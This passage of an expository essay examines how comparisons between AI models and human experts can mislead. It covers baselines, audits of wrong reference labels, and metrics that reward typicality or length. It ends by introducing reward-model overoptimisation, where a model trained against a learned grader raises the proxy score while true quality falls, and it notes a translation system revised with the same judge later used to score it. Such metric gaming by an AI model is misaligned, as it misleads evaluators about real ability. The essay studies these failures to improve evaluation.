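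John Whyte, the chief executive of the American Medical Association, which represents physicians, objected to the essay. According to Landymore's *American Medical Association Fires Back Against Paper* (2026), he mainly argued that some of the studies used simulations rather than blinded experiments and that others contradict the essay's conclusions. In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), Whyte also doubted that anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them, but this concerns patients' preferences and doesn't bear on accuracy.

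The first objection conflates using real cases with blinding the graders, but a study can do either without the other. Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess, whose study Elizabeth Nolan Brown described in Reason in 2026, used emergency-room cases and two graders who did not know whether a diagnosis came from a person or a model. At the first stage, when little information was available, OpenAI's o1 gave the exact or a very close diagnosis in 67.1 percent of cases, compared with 55.3 and 50 percent for the two physicians. The weakness of this study is that two physicians are too few to estimate how often another would have beaten the model.

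Whyte's second objection is harder to settle. He cited a February 2026 study in which patients struggled to get useful help from chatbots. This appears to be the randomised trial by Bean and colleagues in *Nature Medicine* that UCSF's *Editor's Pick* summarises. In that trial, AI performed well on its own, but it did much worse at diagnosis when laypeople supplied the information than when the researchers gave it a written case. The physician Robert Wachter used the same trial to argue that models do best with "curated" facts, meaning a case someone has already organised.

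Wachter (2026) published a reply from Emanuel and Baker-Butler on his site, in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*. They pointed out that the laypeople were relaying someone else's case and could garble it, turning the worst headache of a person's life into a "bad headache". Someone who had the headache might describe it better. This is a good objection to treating the trial as a test of real patients, but the trial still shows that a score on written cases can drop sharply when someone else has to supply the facts.

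They also cited a study of 461 real visits. An AI system questioned patients in an online chat and recommended treatment, then physicians saw the patients and made their own recommendations, with access to the system's. The physicians' recommendations were worse. Of these studies, this one is closest to the comparison the essay needs, because its human group had access to AI help. However, the physicians didn't have to use that help, so the result may include physicians who ignored the system's advice as well as those who considered it.

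The essay bases its general prediction about physicians who use AI on a 2024 analysis of 106 experiments. Adding a person usually lowered performance where AI alone was better than people alone, but the combination helped where people were better. A baseline of unaided doctors can show which case applies to a task, but not how a particular combination would perform. The evidence supports the essay's claim that models outscore individual physicians on a range of simulated and recorded tasks. Support for its claim about the best available care is weaker, because most of the studies used simulations and a few recent ones found physicians equal to AI or better. The essay partly acknowledges this in its caveats.

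### Dermatologists with different amounts of experience

A study in *JAMA Dermatology* shows how much a human baseline can depend on which doctors take the test. *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis* (LaGrego, 2026) describes the study, in which Anriot and colleagues tested 652 physicians on a pool of 1,117 cases between 2023 and 2025. The physicians assigned each skin lesion to one of nine diagnostic categories, using a photograph, a magnified (dermoscopic) image, and notes on the patient and the lesion's history. The researchers deliberately kept rare lesions and poor-quality images in the set.

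| Physicians or model | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Older neural network | 56.7% |
| Physicians with less than 1 year of dermoscopy experience | 59.1% |
| All physicians, on average | 65.9% |
| PanDerm, given images and patient information | 66.3% |
| PanDerm, given the dermoscopic image only | 72.2% |
| Physicians with more than 10 years of experience | 74.2% |

The better version of PanDerm, a model trained on skin images, scored 13 points above the beginners, 6 above the average physician, and 2 below the most experienced group. It roughly matched physicians with 3 to 10 years of experience. The physicians' average of 65.9 percent depends partly on how many beginners signed up, so a study of mainly experts could have reported that the model does worse than doctors.

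The physicians had photographs and patient notes. The table also includes a version of PanDerm that received the same kinds of information, and it scored 66.3 percent, about the same as the physicians' average. The version that beat them was given less information than they were, which may be a sensible way to use the model but makes the comparison uneven.

The model did much better when it only had to distinguish malignant lesions from benign ones. It would rank a random malignant lesion as more suspicious than a random benign one 91 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for the physicians' consensus, so it beat the panel as well as the average reader. Its balanced accuracy, the mean of the shares of malignant and benign lesions it got right, was 0.82. It correctly identified 94 percent of the benign lesions, which implies that it caught about 70 percent of the malignant ones. Expert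 dermatologists caught more. A clinic could reasonably conclude that the model would help an inexperienced doctor avoid unnecessary referrals, but the study doesn't support replacing an expert whose main task is to avoid missing cancers.

### Twelve accountants

In October 2026, Mercor reported that AI outperforms junior accountants. Mercor sells data and benchmarks, so it gains from interest in tests like this one. According to *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026), the company hired 12 accountants to complete four month-end tasks. Each task involved searching a business's files, doing calculations and producing a table of results. The accountants averaged about 37 percent. Claude Opus 5 scored 100 percent in all 20 attempts and took less than ten minutes each time, while most of the accountants' attempts took between 30 minutes and three hours.

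The people in the human baseline were better qualified than the headline implies. All 12 were licensed certified public accountants, with about five and a half years of experience on average. The task writers had expected a junior accountant to score 30 percent and a mid-level one 55 percent, so the group's score was close to their forecast for juniors.

Low scores from qualified people are a reason to look at the tasks. Mercor originally designed them to defeat AI models, and filled them with requirements that are realistic but hard to spot. The requirements also build on one another, so overlooking one number can ruin much of the result. Someone who handles each of ten linked steps correctly 90 percent of the time will get all ten right only 35 percent of the time. An accountant could therefore do most of the work well and still get a poor score. In an office, a colleague might catch the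 slip, and the accountant would already know the company's files. The study's participants had neither advantage, and they had no help from AI.

These conditions probably lowered the human scores, but they are unlikely to explain the whole difference, because the model also beat the best of the 12 accountants, who reached about 90 percent on some work. The evidence supports the claim that Claude Opus 5 completes these four tasks faster and more accurately than individual accountants who are new to the files. Barton agrees that the evidence doesn't cover the rest of the job, such as talking to clients or working out what to ask. Because the model scored 100 percent, we also can't tell from this test how far ahead it is, and harder tasks of the same kind would make the accountants' scores even less informative.

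## Checking whether the reference labels are wrong

Mistakes in the reference labels can make a comparison with even a well-run human baseline misleading, because they can affect the model's score and the human score differently. Evaluators can measure the effect by asking experts to check some of the labels and then recomputing both scores. The result depends heavily on which labels the experts check.

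### How to audit the labels

1. Sort the test items into four groups, according to whether the model matched the reference label and whether the people did.
2. Draw items at random from every group, including the one where everybody matched. Experts can check all of a small group and a sample of a large one.
3. Give each item to at least two experts who had no part in the original labelling. Show the candidate answers in random order, without revealing which came from the reference, the model or a person.
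4. Let the experts choose "both", "neither" or "cannot tell" as well as a single answer.
5. Decide how to settle disagreements between the experts before they start.
6. Recompute the model's score and the people's score on the corrected labels, weighting each group by its size in the full test.

The fourth step matters because people often accept a label they would not have chosen. ImageNet's original labellers saw one proposed label per image and only had to confirm or reject it. Someone who sees a dog on a sofa can truthfully confirm "sofa". *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) instead asked annotators to select every label that applied. It gave them a short list of candidates because searching 1,000 categories for every image would be impractical. The "neither" option also catches faulty questions, such as software tasks whose automated tests reject correct code.

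### Why checking only the disagreements flatters the model

Many audits skip the items where the model matches the reference. Suppose a model matches 920 of 1,000 labels. Experts check the 80 disagreements and find that the model is correct on 30 of them, which suggests a true accuracy of 95.0 percent. But suppose the shared answer is wrong on 18 of the 920 matches. The model is then correct on 920 − 18 + 30 = 932 items, or 93.2 percent. Checking only disagreements can never lower the model's score, because the model keeps every point it gained by matching a wrong label.

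The same shortcut distorts the comparison with people. Suppose people matched 910 of the original labels. On the 30 labels that the experts overturned, people gave 20 correct answers and 10 wrong labels. On the 18 shared errors, they gave 12 correct answers and repeated 6 wrong labels. If all the other labels are correct, the scores are as follows.

| Labels used for scoring | Model | People | Model's lead |
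|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.0% | 91.0% | 1.0 points |
| Corrected only where the model disagreed | 95.0% | 92.0% | 3.0 points |
| Corrected everywhere | 93.2% | 92.6% | 0.6 points |

The one-sided audit triples the model's lead, while the full audit nearly halves it.

Experts don't have to check all 920 matches. If they check a random 200 and find 4 shared errors, the estimated accuracy is

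0.92 × (196/200) + 0.08 × (30/80) = 0.932

The 95 percent interval for the rate of shared errors is about 0.5 to 5 percent, so the model's accuracy on these 1,000 items could be from about 90.4 to 94.5 percent. This range is wide, but it excludes 95.0 percent.

Medical statisticians call the one-sided method *discrepant analysis* or *discrepant resolution*. Laboratories use it to compare a new diagnostic test with an older, imperfect one, retesting only the patients on whom the two disagree. In its 2007 guidance, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives an example in which the two tests agree on 211 of 220 patients (95.9 percent). A definitive test then agrees with the new test on eight of the nine disagreements, which raises the apparent agreement to 219. Both tests are also wrong about seven other patients, but nobody retests those patients because the two results agree.

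| | After retesting only disagreements | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Patients the new test classifies correctly | 219 of 220 (99.5%) | 212 of 220 (96.4%) |
| Patients with the condition whom it detects | 45 of 46 (97.8%) | 44 of 51 (86.3%) |

The overall figure is about 3 points too high, but the detection rate is more than 11 points too high because six of the seven shared errors were missed cases. The FDA also points out that tossing a coin to settle the disagreements would raise the apparent agreement. With nine disagreements, it would rise to about 98 percent on average.

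The FDA advises that an unbiased estimate requires using a definitive test on at least some of the patients on whom the first two tests agree. A systematic review, *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, reports that experts typically advise against discrepant analysis. Researchers still use it. *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel* (2026) reports that positive agreement "improved to 95.3%" after the researchers investigated 62 discrepant results. *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* (2026) describes a better approach. The researchers sent samples with discrepant results to a laboratory that did not know the original results, reported its findings separately and left the main agreement figures unchanged.

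### Label errors in widely used tests

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) reports a search for wrong labels in ten popular test sets. The search algorithm, called confident learning, starts with a model's predicted probabilities for items it was not trained on. It uses them to estimate how often items in each category are labeled as each of the others, which gives an expected number of errors. It then flags that many items, starting with those where the predicted probability of another label most exceeds that of the given label.

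Five crowd workers then looked at each flagged item and chose the given label, the model's preferred label, both or neither. Northcutt and colleagues counted the given label as wrong if fewer than three workers chose it. For the two largest tests, they checked a random sample of the flagged items and scaled up the result.

| Test | Content | Estimated label errors |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 0.15% |
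| CIFAR-10 | Small photographs, 10 categories | 0.54% |
| 20news | Newsgroup posts | 1.09% |
| AudioSet | Sound clips | 1.35% |
| Caltech-256 | Photographs of objects | 1.54% |
| IMDB | Film reviews | 2.90% |
| Amazon Reviews | Product reviews | 3.90% |
| ImageNet | Photographs, 1,000 categories | 5.83% |
| CIFAR-100 | Small photographs, 100 categories | 5.85% |
| QuickDraw | Doodles | 10.12% |

The average is 3.3 percent, but these estimates miss any error that the algorithm did not flag. To see how many it missed, experts reviewed a random unflagged image from each ImageNet category and found a problem with 16 percent of the labels. Northcutt and colleagues therefore put ImageNet's true rate closer to 20 percent. In more than half of the problems among the unflagged images, the label was right but a second label also applied. If such cases are excluded, their figures imply that about 9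 percent of ImageNet's labels are wrong.

Some of the estimates are also too high, because the crowd workers made mistakes. Chong, Hong and Manning (2022), in *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, began with the same checking procedure and found that some workers answered unreasonably fast. They added safeguards and had new workers recheck the flagged reviews. These workers judged the original label correct for 249 of the 725 supposed errors on IMDB and 328 of the 732 on Amazon Reviews. They also found some errors the first workers had missed. Overall, the estimate for IMDB falls from 2.9 to about 2.2 percent.

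Correcting the labels hardly changed the overall ranking of 34 ImageNet models, but the ranking almost reversed on the images whose labels the workers had replaced. NASNet, a large network, ranked first on the original labels of these images and 29th on the corrected ones, while the much smaller ResNet-18 went from last to first. Part of this reversal was unavoidable, since a model that reproduces the wrong label for an image cannot also give the right one. But it also shows that the large models had learned ImageNet's systematic mistakes more thoroughly. Northcutt and colleagues calculated that another small network, ResNet-50, would fall behind ResNet-18 if wrong labels made up about 9 percent of the test instead of 2.9 percent.

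ResNet-50 rose to second place on the corrected images, but a ResNet-50 network had suggested the corrections. Using a different model to flag labels might have produced a different order.

### Repeated corrections to ImageNet

*Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier attempt to correct the labels. The researchers collected candidate labels from a varied set of models and asked people to judge them. The best models at the time predicted these judgments better than the original ImageNet labels they were scored against. But some of the apparent progress on the original labels came from models learning quirks of how those labels were made.

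*When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022) reviewed every remaining mistake by a few top models on a version of ImageNet that allows several correct labels. The best models already scored about 97 percent. Nearly half of their mistakes turned out to be acceptable answers, while 40 percent were obviously wrong to human reviewers. If half of the remaining 3 percent were acceptable, the score would rise to about 98.5 percent. But the review didn't check answers that matched the labels, and if the model and the label were both wrong in just about 1.5 percent of those cases, the gain would disappear.

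*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, August 2026) is the most thorough correction of ImageNet's validation labels so far. It found that about 12 percent of the original labels are incorrect. A third of the images have more than one correct label, and 3.8 percent show nothing from any of the 1,000 categories. If 12 percent of the labels are wrong, the noise ceiling is at most about 88 percent, and a model that scores clearly higher on the original labels must be reproducing some of the errors.

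With the new labels, accuracy rose by up to 1.2 percent for models trained on labelled images and by 5 to 6 percent for language models that can process images. The first group probably gained less because ImageNet's training and test labels came from the same process, so those models had already scored higher on the old test labels by reproducing its mistakes. The new labels could also be biased towards language models, since Volkov and colleagues used language models to help make them.

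### Using models to find suspect labels

Models can greatly reduce the number of labels people need to check in an audit. Chong and colleagues sorted test items by the probability a trained language model assigned to their labels, then had people check the least probable ones first. When the number of items checked equaled the expected number of errors, they found up to 69 percent of the errors.

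The method works less well on mistakes that the model has learned. Chong and colleagues tested it on tweets in which each word has a part-of-speech label. In one version, they inserted individual crowd workers' mistakes into 5 percent of the labels. Checking the most suspicious 10 percent of labels caught 88 percent of the errors. In another version, the labels were the crowd's majority votes, and about 20 percent of them differed from the experts' labels. Checking the most suspicious 41 percent caught only 65 percent of those errors, compared with the 41 percent that a random check of the same size would have caught. The model had trained on labels with the same kinds of mistakes, so the method didn't flag many of them as suspicious.

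Chong and colleagues warn against using one model to clean a test that will compare different models, because the corrections may favour similar models. Using several unrelated models to flag possibly wrong labels reduces this risk. Experts still need to check some items that no model flagged, since models from different companies can make the same mistakes.

### A word-sense test where labels decided the ranking

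*English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, September 2026) audits a test in which a system reads a passage and picks the right sense of one word. For example, the system must decide whether "bank" means a riverside or a financial institution. The possible senses come from WordNet, a large database of English word meanings. Another group had already corrected the test in 2022, leaving 4,917 items.

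The audit went as follows:

1. Eight variants of GPT-5.5 answered every item. The team flagged the 363 items on which at least six variants disagreed with the reference label.
2. Three professional lexicographers reviewed the flagged items independently. They saw the context and all the WordNet senses, but not the reference label, the models' answers or each other's choices. They could also reply that no sense fitted or that the text was defective.
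3. If at least two lexicographers chose the same sense, it became the label. If at least two could not answer, or all three chose differently, the team removed the item.

The lexicographers changed 211 labels and kept 96, and the team removed the other 56 items. For example, "week" in a sentence about talks during "the past week" was originally labeled with the sense of seven days starting on a Sunday. All three lexicographers chose the sense that covers any seven days.

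The team then scored the same answers against three versions of the labels.

| System | Original labels | Labels from 2022 | Labels from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 85.4% | 91.8% | 95.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 85.6% | 91.9% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.2% | 92.1% | 94.9% |
| ConSeC | 81.8% | 84.2% | 84.9% |
| SANDWiCH | 86.6% | 86.1% | 85.2% |

SANDWiCH and ConSeC are specialised systems trained on labelled word senses. SANDWiCH ranked first of 11 systems on the original labels but sixth on the newest ones, although its answers had not changed. The three large language models gained about 10 points each and are now statistically tied for first.

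The published test labels may have been in these models' training data. Philippov and colleagues argue that a model repeating memorised labels would have lost points when those labels changed. Instead, the 2026 corrections changed the marking of 190 of GPT-5.5's answers from wrong to right and only 5 from right to wrong.

The corrections are much weaker evidence against memorisation for GPT-5.5 than they seem. The lexicographers could only change labels that differed from GPT-5.5's answers, so they would not have reviewed any wrong label that the model had memorised. The result for Claude Fable 5 is more informative because the team chose the items without using this model and before its release. The corrections turned 177 of its answers from wrong to right and 17 from right to wrong, so it is unlikely that the model was mostly reproducing published labels. It could still have memorised some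 of the labels that nobody reviewed.

Philippov and colleagues say they did not audit a random sample of the other 4,554 items. Instead, they measured how often five other model families disputed the labels on those items. All five disputed 0.35 percent of the labels, and at least four disputed 1.1 percent. This check can't reveal errors that the models share, and they do share some. For instance, all three leading models misread "negotiation" in "negotiation text". The models also agreed with each other on the reviewed items more than the lexicographers did. If GPT-5.5's answer matches a wrong label on 1 percent of the unreviewed items, its true score is 94.7 percent instead of 95.6.

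The lexicographers' review was also not fully blind. The software highlighted senses that earlier annotators or the models had identified as plausible, to make long lists easier to read. It did not show where each highlight came from, and the lexicographers were told that highlights were not hints, but the team did not measure whether the highlights influenced them. One lexicographer is also an author of the paper, although she could not change a label without a colleague's agreement.

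A separate experiment gives better evidence that the language models were not just imposing their own habits. GPT-5.5 relabelled the 226,036 examples in SemCor, which the older specialised systems train on, and changed 21 percent of the labels. Retraining three of these systems on the new labels, with nothing else changed, raised their scores on the test's original human labels by 2.4 to 3.4 points. If GPT-5.5 had mainly replaced human judgments with its own quirks, those scores should have fallen.

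### Items with no single true label

Even the three professional lexicographers often disagreed about word senses, and all chose the same sense for only 35.5 percent of the 363 flagged items. In a sentence about a court ruling that found "no evidence" of a jury acting from passion, two chose the everyday sense of "evidence" and one chose the legal sense, and each gave a reasonable explanation. WordNet listed only a medical sense of "mute", so none of the available answers was right for a sentence describing politicians who choose to stay silent.

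Some of this disagreement comes from WordNet's very fine distinctions. When Philippov and colleagues merged closely related senses, the three lexicographers agreed on 63.1 percent of the items, and GPT-5.5's accuracy on the 307 reviewed items that stayed in the test rose from 66.1 to 87.0 percent. Merging answers can only raise a score, so the team also merged senses at random into groups of the same sizes. Random merging raised scores by 9 to 10 points on average, about half as much, which suggests that many of the original disputes were over differences that hardly matter.

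Before the senses were merged, the lexicographers agreed with each other more than with the models (a kappa of 0.60 against 0.55), but afterwards both kappas were 0.81. The team used a grouping that its own company had developed for a language-learning product, but three public groupings also left no statistically detectable difference. A claim that models match experts at this task therefore has to specify how finely the test divides the senses.

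Removing disputed items can hide how much the score depends on them. For medical tests that return unclear results, the FDA suggests reporting one set of figures that counts those results as positive and another that counts them as negative. Evaluators can similarly calculate the score twice, counting every removed item first as wrong and then as right. For GPT-5.5 on the word-sense test, this gives a range of 94.5 to 95.6 percent. The range is wider than the gap between the three leading models, so their ranking could depend on how the team treated 56 items. When several answers are defensible, evaluators can also accept any of them, or keep each expert's choice and report how often the model agrees with each expert.

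### When the experts are the standard being surpassed

An expert audit assumes that the experts are better judges than the model, which is hard to defend if the model is meant to correct experts' mistakes. *The Gold Standard Paradox in Digital Image Analysis* (Aeffner et al., 2017) describes this problem in pathology. Developers build image-analysis software partly to avoid pathologists' known visual biases, but they validate it against pathologists' scores. If the software avoids a bias that the pathologists share, its correct answers count as errors.

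Asking more pathologists to look at the same images would not remove a bias they share. Statistical methods can't resolve this either. The FDA notes that a new test will agree poorly with an imperfect standard whether it is better or worse than the standard.

*Simplified Artificial Intelligence Terminology for Pathologists* distinguishes a "gold standard", meaning the most accurate information available, from "ground truth", which in practice often means expert opinion. In cancer diagnosis, a gold standard can require molecular tests, long follow-up and records of the patient's outcome. This evidence is expensive, but evaluators may need it for only a small part of the test set. The most useful cases to check are those where the software and the pathologists disagree, plus a random sample of those where they agree.

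## Checking whether the metric rewards the wrong thing

Even with sound labels and a fair human baseline, a model can beat people on a metric while doing the task worse. This happens when the metric rewards something other than skill, such as staying close to the average or using common words.

### How a model that ignores the items can tie with people

Suppose people rate the quality of some essays. True quality has a variance of 1 across the essays, and each rating equals the true quality plus random noise, also with a variance of 1. A person's average squared error against true quality is then 1. A model that ignores the essays and gives every one the average score also has an average squared error of 1, because its error equals the variance of true quality. If the variance of the raters' noise is above 1, the model's error is lower than a person's.

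| Source of the ratings | Average squared error | Correlation with true quality |
|---|---|---|
| Person, noise variance 1 | 1.0 | 0.71 |
| Person, noise variance 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.63 |
| Model that always gives the average | 1.0 | None, because its ratings never vary |
| First person, with each rating moved halfway to the average | 0.5 | 0.71 |

The last row shows why squared error is unfair to the person. Their ratings are informative but too spread out, and a simple adjustment halves the error without changing how they rank the essays. Scoring against another rater instead of true quality would not help, because that rater's noise adds the same amount to both errors.

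Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2024) report in *CycleResearcher* that their AI reviewer predicted reviewers' scores for scientific papers with a mean absolute error 26.89 percent lower than that of individual human reviewers. They checked that it did not simply give median scores. But its output is the average of several simulated reviewers' scores, and averages vary less than single scores, so part of its lower error could come from the narrower range of its scores.

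Other results suggest this concern is realistic. In *Review Arcade* (2026), the best language model had a mean absolute error of 0.65, only slightly below the 0.68 from predicting the same score for every paper. *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research* (2025) used correlation instead. On papers from ICLR 2024, a machine-learning conference, a trained score predictor had a correlation of 0.33 with reviewers' average scores, while a single human reviewer had a correlation of 0.41 with the average of the others. This predictor was not the model Weng and colleagues tested, so the result does not refute theirs, but it shows why a low error is not enough to claim that a model outperforms reviewers.

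Changing the prompt can lower a model's error without much improving how it ranks submissions. Qin, Jie and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review*, had DeepSeek-V3.2 rate 7,083 ICLR submissions. Adding instructions to be selective and to choose the lower rating when undecided cut its average overestimate from 1.46 points to 0.20 and its mean absolute error from 1.58 to 0.94. Its rank correlation with the reviewers' scores barely changed, from 0.377 to 0.387. Another prompt brought its average rating within about 0.05 points of the reviewers' average but reduced the rank correlation to 0.321.

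Some researchers who study automated grading use a measure that has the constant prediction built in as its zero point. *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (2026) defines it as

PRMSE = 1 − (average squared error against true scores) / (variance of true scores)

PRMSE (proportional reduction in mean squared error) requires more than one human score for some items, so that researchers can separate true scores from rating noise. The constant model is uninformative and correctly gets 0, but so does the first person in the table before the adjustment. Evaluators therefore still need a correlation to see that the person's ratings are informative.

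### When similarity to a reference text stands in for quality

Many tests of writing score a text by the words it shares with a reference text. A simple version of ROUGE, a family of metrics for summaries, measures the share of the reference's words that also appear in the summary. Suppose the reference is "The council rejected the budget." A system that writes "The council approved the budget" matches four of the five words and scores 0.8. A person who writes "Councillors voted down the spending plan" matches only one "the" and scores 0.2, even though only the person's summary is correct. Extra words can never lower this score, so it also favours long summaries.

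The 2015 COCO Captioning Challenge, in which systems described photographs in a sentence, showed this problem on a large scale. Crowd workers had written five reference captions for each image. To obtain a human score, Chen, Fang and colleagues (*Microsoft COCO Captions*, 2015) collected one more caption per test image and scored it as if a system had written it. The organisers ranked teams by CIDEr. This metric compares the sequences of one to four words in a caption with those in the references and gives more weight to sequences that are rare across the collection.

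Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues (2016), in *Show and Tell*, describe Google's entry, which came first on CIDEr and tied for first with human judges.

| Measure | Google's system | People |
|---|---|---|
| CIDEr | 0.943 | 0.854 |
| BLEU-4 (another word-overlap metric) | 0.309 | 0.217 |
| Captions judged as good as a human caption, or better | 27.3% | 63.8% |
| Average correctness, from 1 to 5 | 4.1 | 4.8 |
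| Average detail, from 1 to 5 | 2.7 | 3.4 |

Seven systems had higher CIDEr scores than people, yet the judges clearly preferred the human captions. People describing the same photograph choose different words and notice different details, so a caption made of the most typical phrases will match the references better than most people's captions do. The constant model had a similar advantage. An early version of Google's system often produced typical captions that were exact copies of existing ones, with 80 percent of its top choices appearing word for word in the training data. The team also used CIDEr to choose a setting for the system's caption search.

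Anderson, Fernando and colleagues (2016), in *SPICE*, compared several metrics with 255,000 human judgments from the challenge. Across the entries, the share of captions that judges rated at least as good as a human one had a correlation of 0.05 with BLEU-4, 0.43 with CIDEr and 0.88 with the group's own metric, SPICE, which compares the objects, attributes and relationships that captions mention. BLEU-4 also had a correlation of −0.63 with the judges' ratings of detail. SPICE was the only metric to rank human captions first, but it was hardly better than CIDEr for individual captions. On another dataset, their correlations with human ratings of individual captions were 0.45 and 0.44, compared with 0.73 between people.

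A good human translation can lose points just for differing from the reference. In 2019, judges of German-to-English translations at WMT, the main annual machine-translation competition, saw a human reference translation alongside each candidate. *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020) argues that this may have penalised a second human translation for differing from the reference, and so helped the best system reach parity with people.

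The reference may also be worse than the translations being tested. In *REBEAL*, Kim, Park and Kim (2026) examined WMT campaigns in which annotators had marked errors in both the human references and the systems' output. A human reference ranked first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of three in 2024. Depending on the language pair, between 19 and 87 percent of reference segments contained at least one error. When a system's translation is better than the reference, scoring it by similarity to the reference can penalise its improvements.

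### Translation metrics that rank above human annotators

Newer translation metrics use trained models instead of counting shared words. Researchers test them by comparing their scores with human annotators' judgments of the same translations. In *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?*, Proietti, Perrella and Navigli (2025) asked where other human annotators would rank on such a test.

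The study used seven test sets from 2020 to 2024, each with at least two sets of human judgments on the same translations. One set of judgments served as the reference, and the other sets and the metrics were scored against it. The study kept only passages for which no annotator contributed to more than one set of judgments, because shared annotators would have inflated human agreement. The scores measured how accurately each metric or set of human judgments ranked whole translation systems and different translations of the same passage.

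| Test set | Ranking systems: best human / best metric listed | Ranking translations: best human / best metric listed |
|---|---|---|
| English to German, 2020 | 96.5 / 86.8 | 58.9 / 51.7 |
| English to German, 2023 | 93.5 / 94.5 | 58.4 / 62.5 |
| English to Spanish, 2024 | 80.1 / 86.1 | 63.8 / 69.2 |

People who followed the same detailed procedure as the reference annotators were consistently at the top only in 2020. Proietti and colleagues nevertheless consider it premature to claim that metrics have reached human parity, for several reasons:

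- The measure for ranking translations may favour metrics because they give continuous scores, while people choose from a limited set of values.
- Some of the annotations may be poor. In the 2023 English-to-German set, most human annotators were statistically level with BLEU, a simple word-overlap metric, though that set had only 145 passages.
- A metric can score well by matching the habits of the annotators who supplied the reference judgments. In the 2024 set, the competing humans also followed a different procedure from the reference annotators.
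- The translations may be too easy to judge. A metric that assesses only fluency tied with the human annotators at ranking systems in 2024 and beat them at ranking translations.

The fluency metric's result undermines a claim of parity the most. Such a metric cannot detect when a fluent sentence means something different from the original, so a test on which it matches people is a poor measure of the ability to judge meaning. *Omnilingual MT* (2026) reports mistakes of this kind getting past metrics, with high automatic scores for sentences in which only the most important word was mistranslated.

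### Comparing a whole curve with one point

The way a medical study summarises doctors' results can favour the model. *Sensitivity* is the share of sick patients that a test detects, and *specificity* is the share of healthy patients that it clears. A model usually gives each patient a score, and lowering the threshold for calling someone sick raises sensitivity but lowers specificity. The *ROC curve* shows every combination of the two that the model can reach. A doctor who answers only yes or no has a single combination, called an *operating point*.

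Suppose a cautious doctor has 95 percent sensitivity and 60 percent specificity, and a colleague has the reverse. Averaging them gives an imaginary doctor with 77.5 percent on both. A model with 80 percent on both beats this average but is worse than either doctor. Under the standard assumption that evidence of disease follows normal distributions with equal spread, the two doctors are equally skilled and differ only in their thresholds. With a threshold halfway between theirs, either would reach about 83 percent on both measures. At the cautious doctor's 60 percent specificity, the model's sensitivity would be about 92 percent, below the doctor's 95.

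Oakden-Rayner and Palmer (2020), in *Docs are ROCs*, cite a review in which at least 70 percent of publications comparing people with AI used average sensitivity and specificity. They recommend fitting a summary ROC curve to the doctors' points instead, as researchers do when they combine studies of a diagnostic test. The area under an ROC curve is 1 for a perfect test and 0.5 for guessing. A well-known skin-cancer model had an area of 0.94, while the 22 dermatologists had an area of 0.97 (95 percent interval 0.96 to 0.98). The dermatologists had looked worse than the model because their average point fell below its curve. CheXNet, a pneumonia detector that its developers had reported as significantly better than radiologists, had an area of 0.77, compared with 0.73 for four radiologists (interval 0.66 to 0.83).

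These reanalyses are approximate because Oakden-Rayner and Palmer read most of the doctors' results off published graphs. The area also depends on how the fitted curve extends beyond the doctors' actual points. Asking doctors for graded suspicion scores avoids this problem, although many doctors don't normally work that way. *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (2026) used such scores to draw radiologists' own curve for mammograms, and the AI system was still substantially ahead even in this fairer comparison.

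### AI graders that favour length or a familiar style

Developers increasingly use language models to grade other models' answers. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) compared 11 models with human judgments on 20 datasets. For some datasets, it estimated an "upper bound" from the agreement between one rater and the combined ratings. When rating generated recipes, GPT-4o reached a correlation of 0.78, above the upper bound of 0.65, but it scored below the bound on every other dataset that had one. Like other figures based on agreement between people, this upper bound is only a comparison point.

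Every model's graded ratings agreed more with non-experts than with experts. The models also agreed with people less on machine-written than on human-written text, which Bavaresco and colleagues take as a sign of bias towards machine output. That evidence is indirect, because the two kinds of text came from different tasks, some of which may be harder to grade.

Length can raise scores too. *Beyond Rating* (2026) measured how closely reviewers' summaries matched the papers they described, and found that AI reviewers' higher scores often reflected wordiness and retained detail rather than better synthesis. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026), every language model wrote much longer reviews than people did. Evaluators can test for this by checking how often the grader picks the longer answer, and by repeating the comparison on answers of similar length.

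*AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'* (Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues, 2026) found that readers and automatic metrics ranked human and AI translations in opposite order. Fifteen keen readers read the openings of 15 recent novels, each in a published human translation and an AI translation. They compared passages of about 300 words without knowing which was which, and preferred the human version in 522 of 772 judgments. Every automatic metric scored the AI versions higher on average. LiTransProQA, an AI judge, gave the AI translations 0.996 and the human ones 0.920.

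None of these metrics used a reference translation, so dependence on a reference cannot explain the result. But the AI system used a modified version of LiTransProQA to review its drafts and decide which passages to revise. A high LiTransProQA score therefore partly measured how well the system had met its own target.

### Training against a learned reward

The same problem can grow during training when developers reward a model for high scores from a learned grader. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao and colleagues (2022) used a "gold" reward model in place of people, because collecting enough human labels would have been too expensive. They trained proxy reward models on the gold model's labels, then optimised a language model for a proxy's score, either by reinforcement learning or by generating several answers and keeping the one the proxy scored highest. The gold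 score rose at first, but with enough optimisation it fell.

For reinforcement learning, the change in the gold score followed

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

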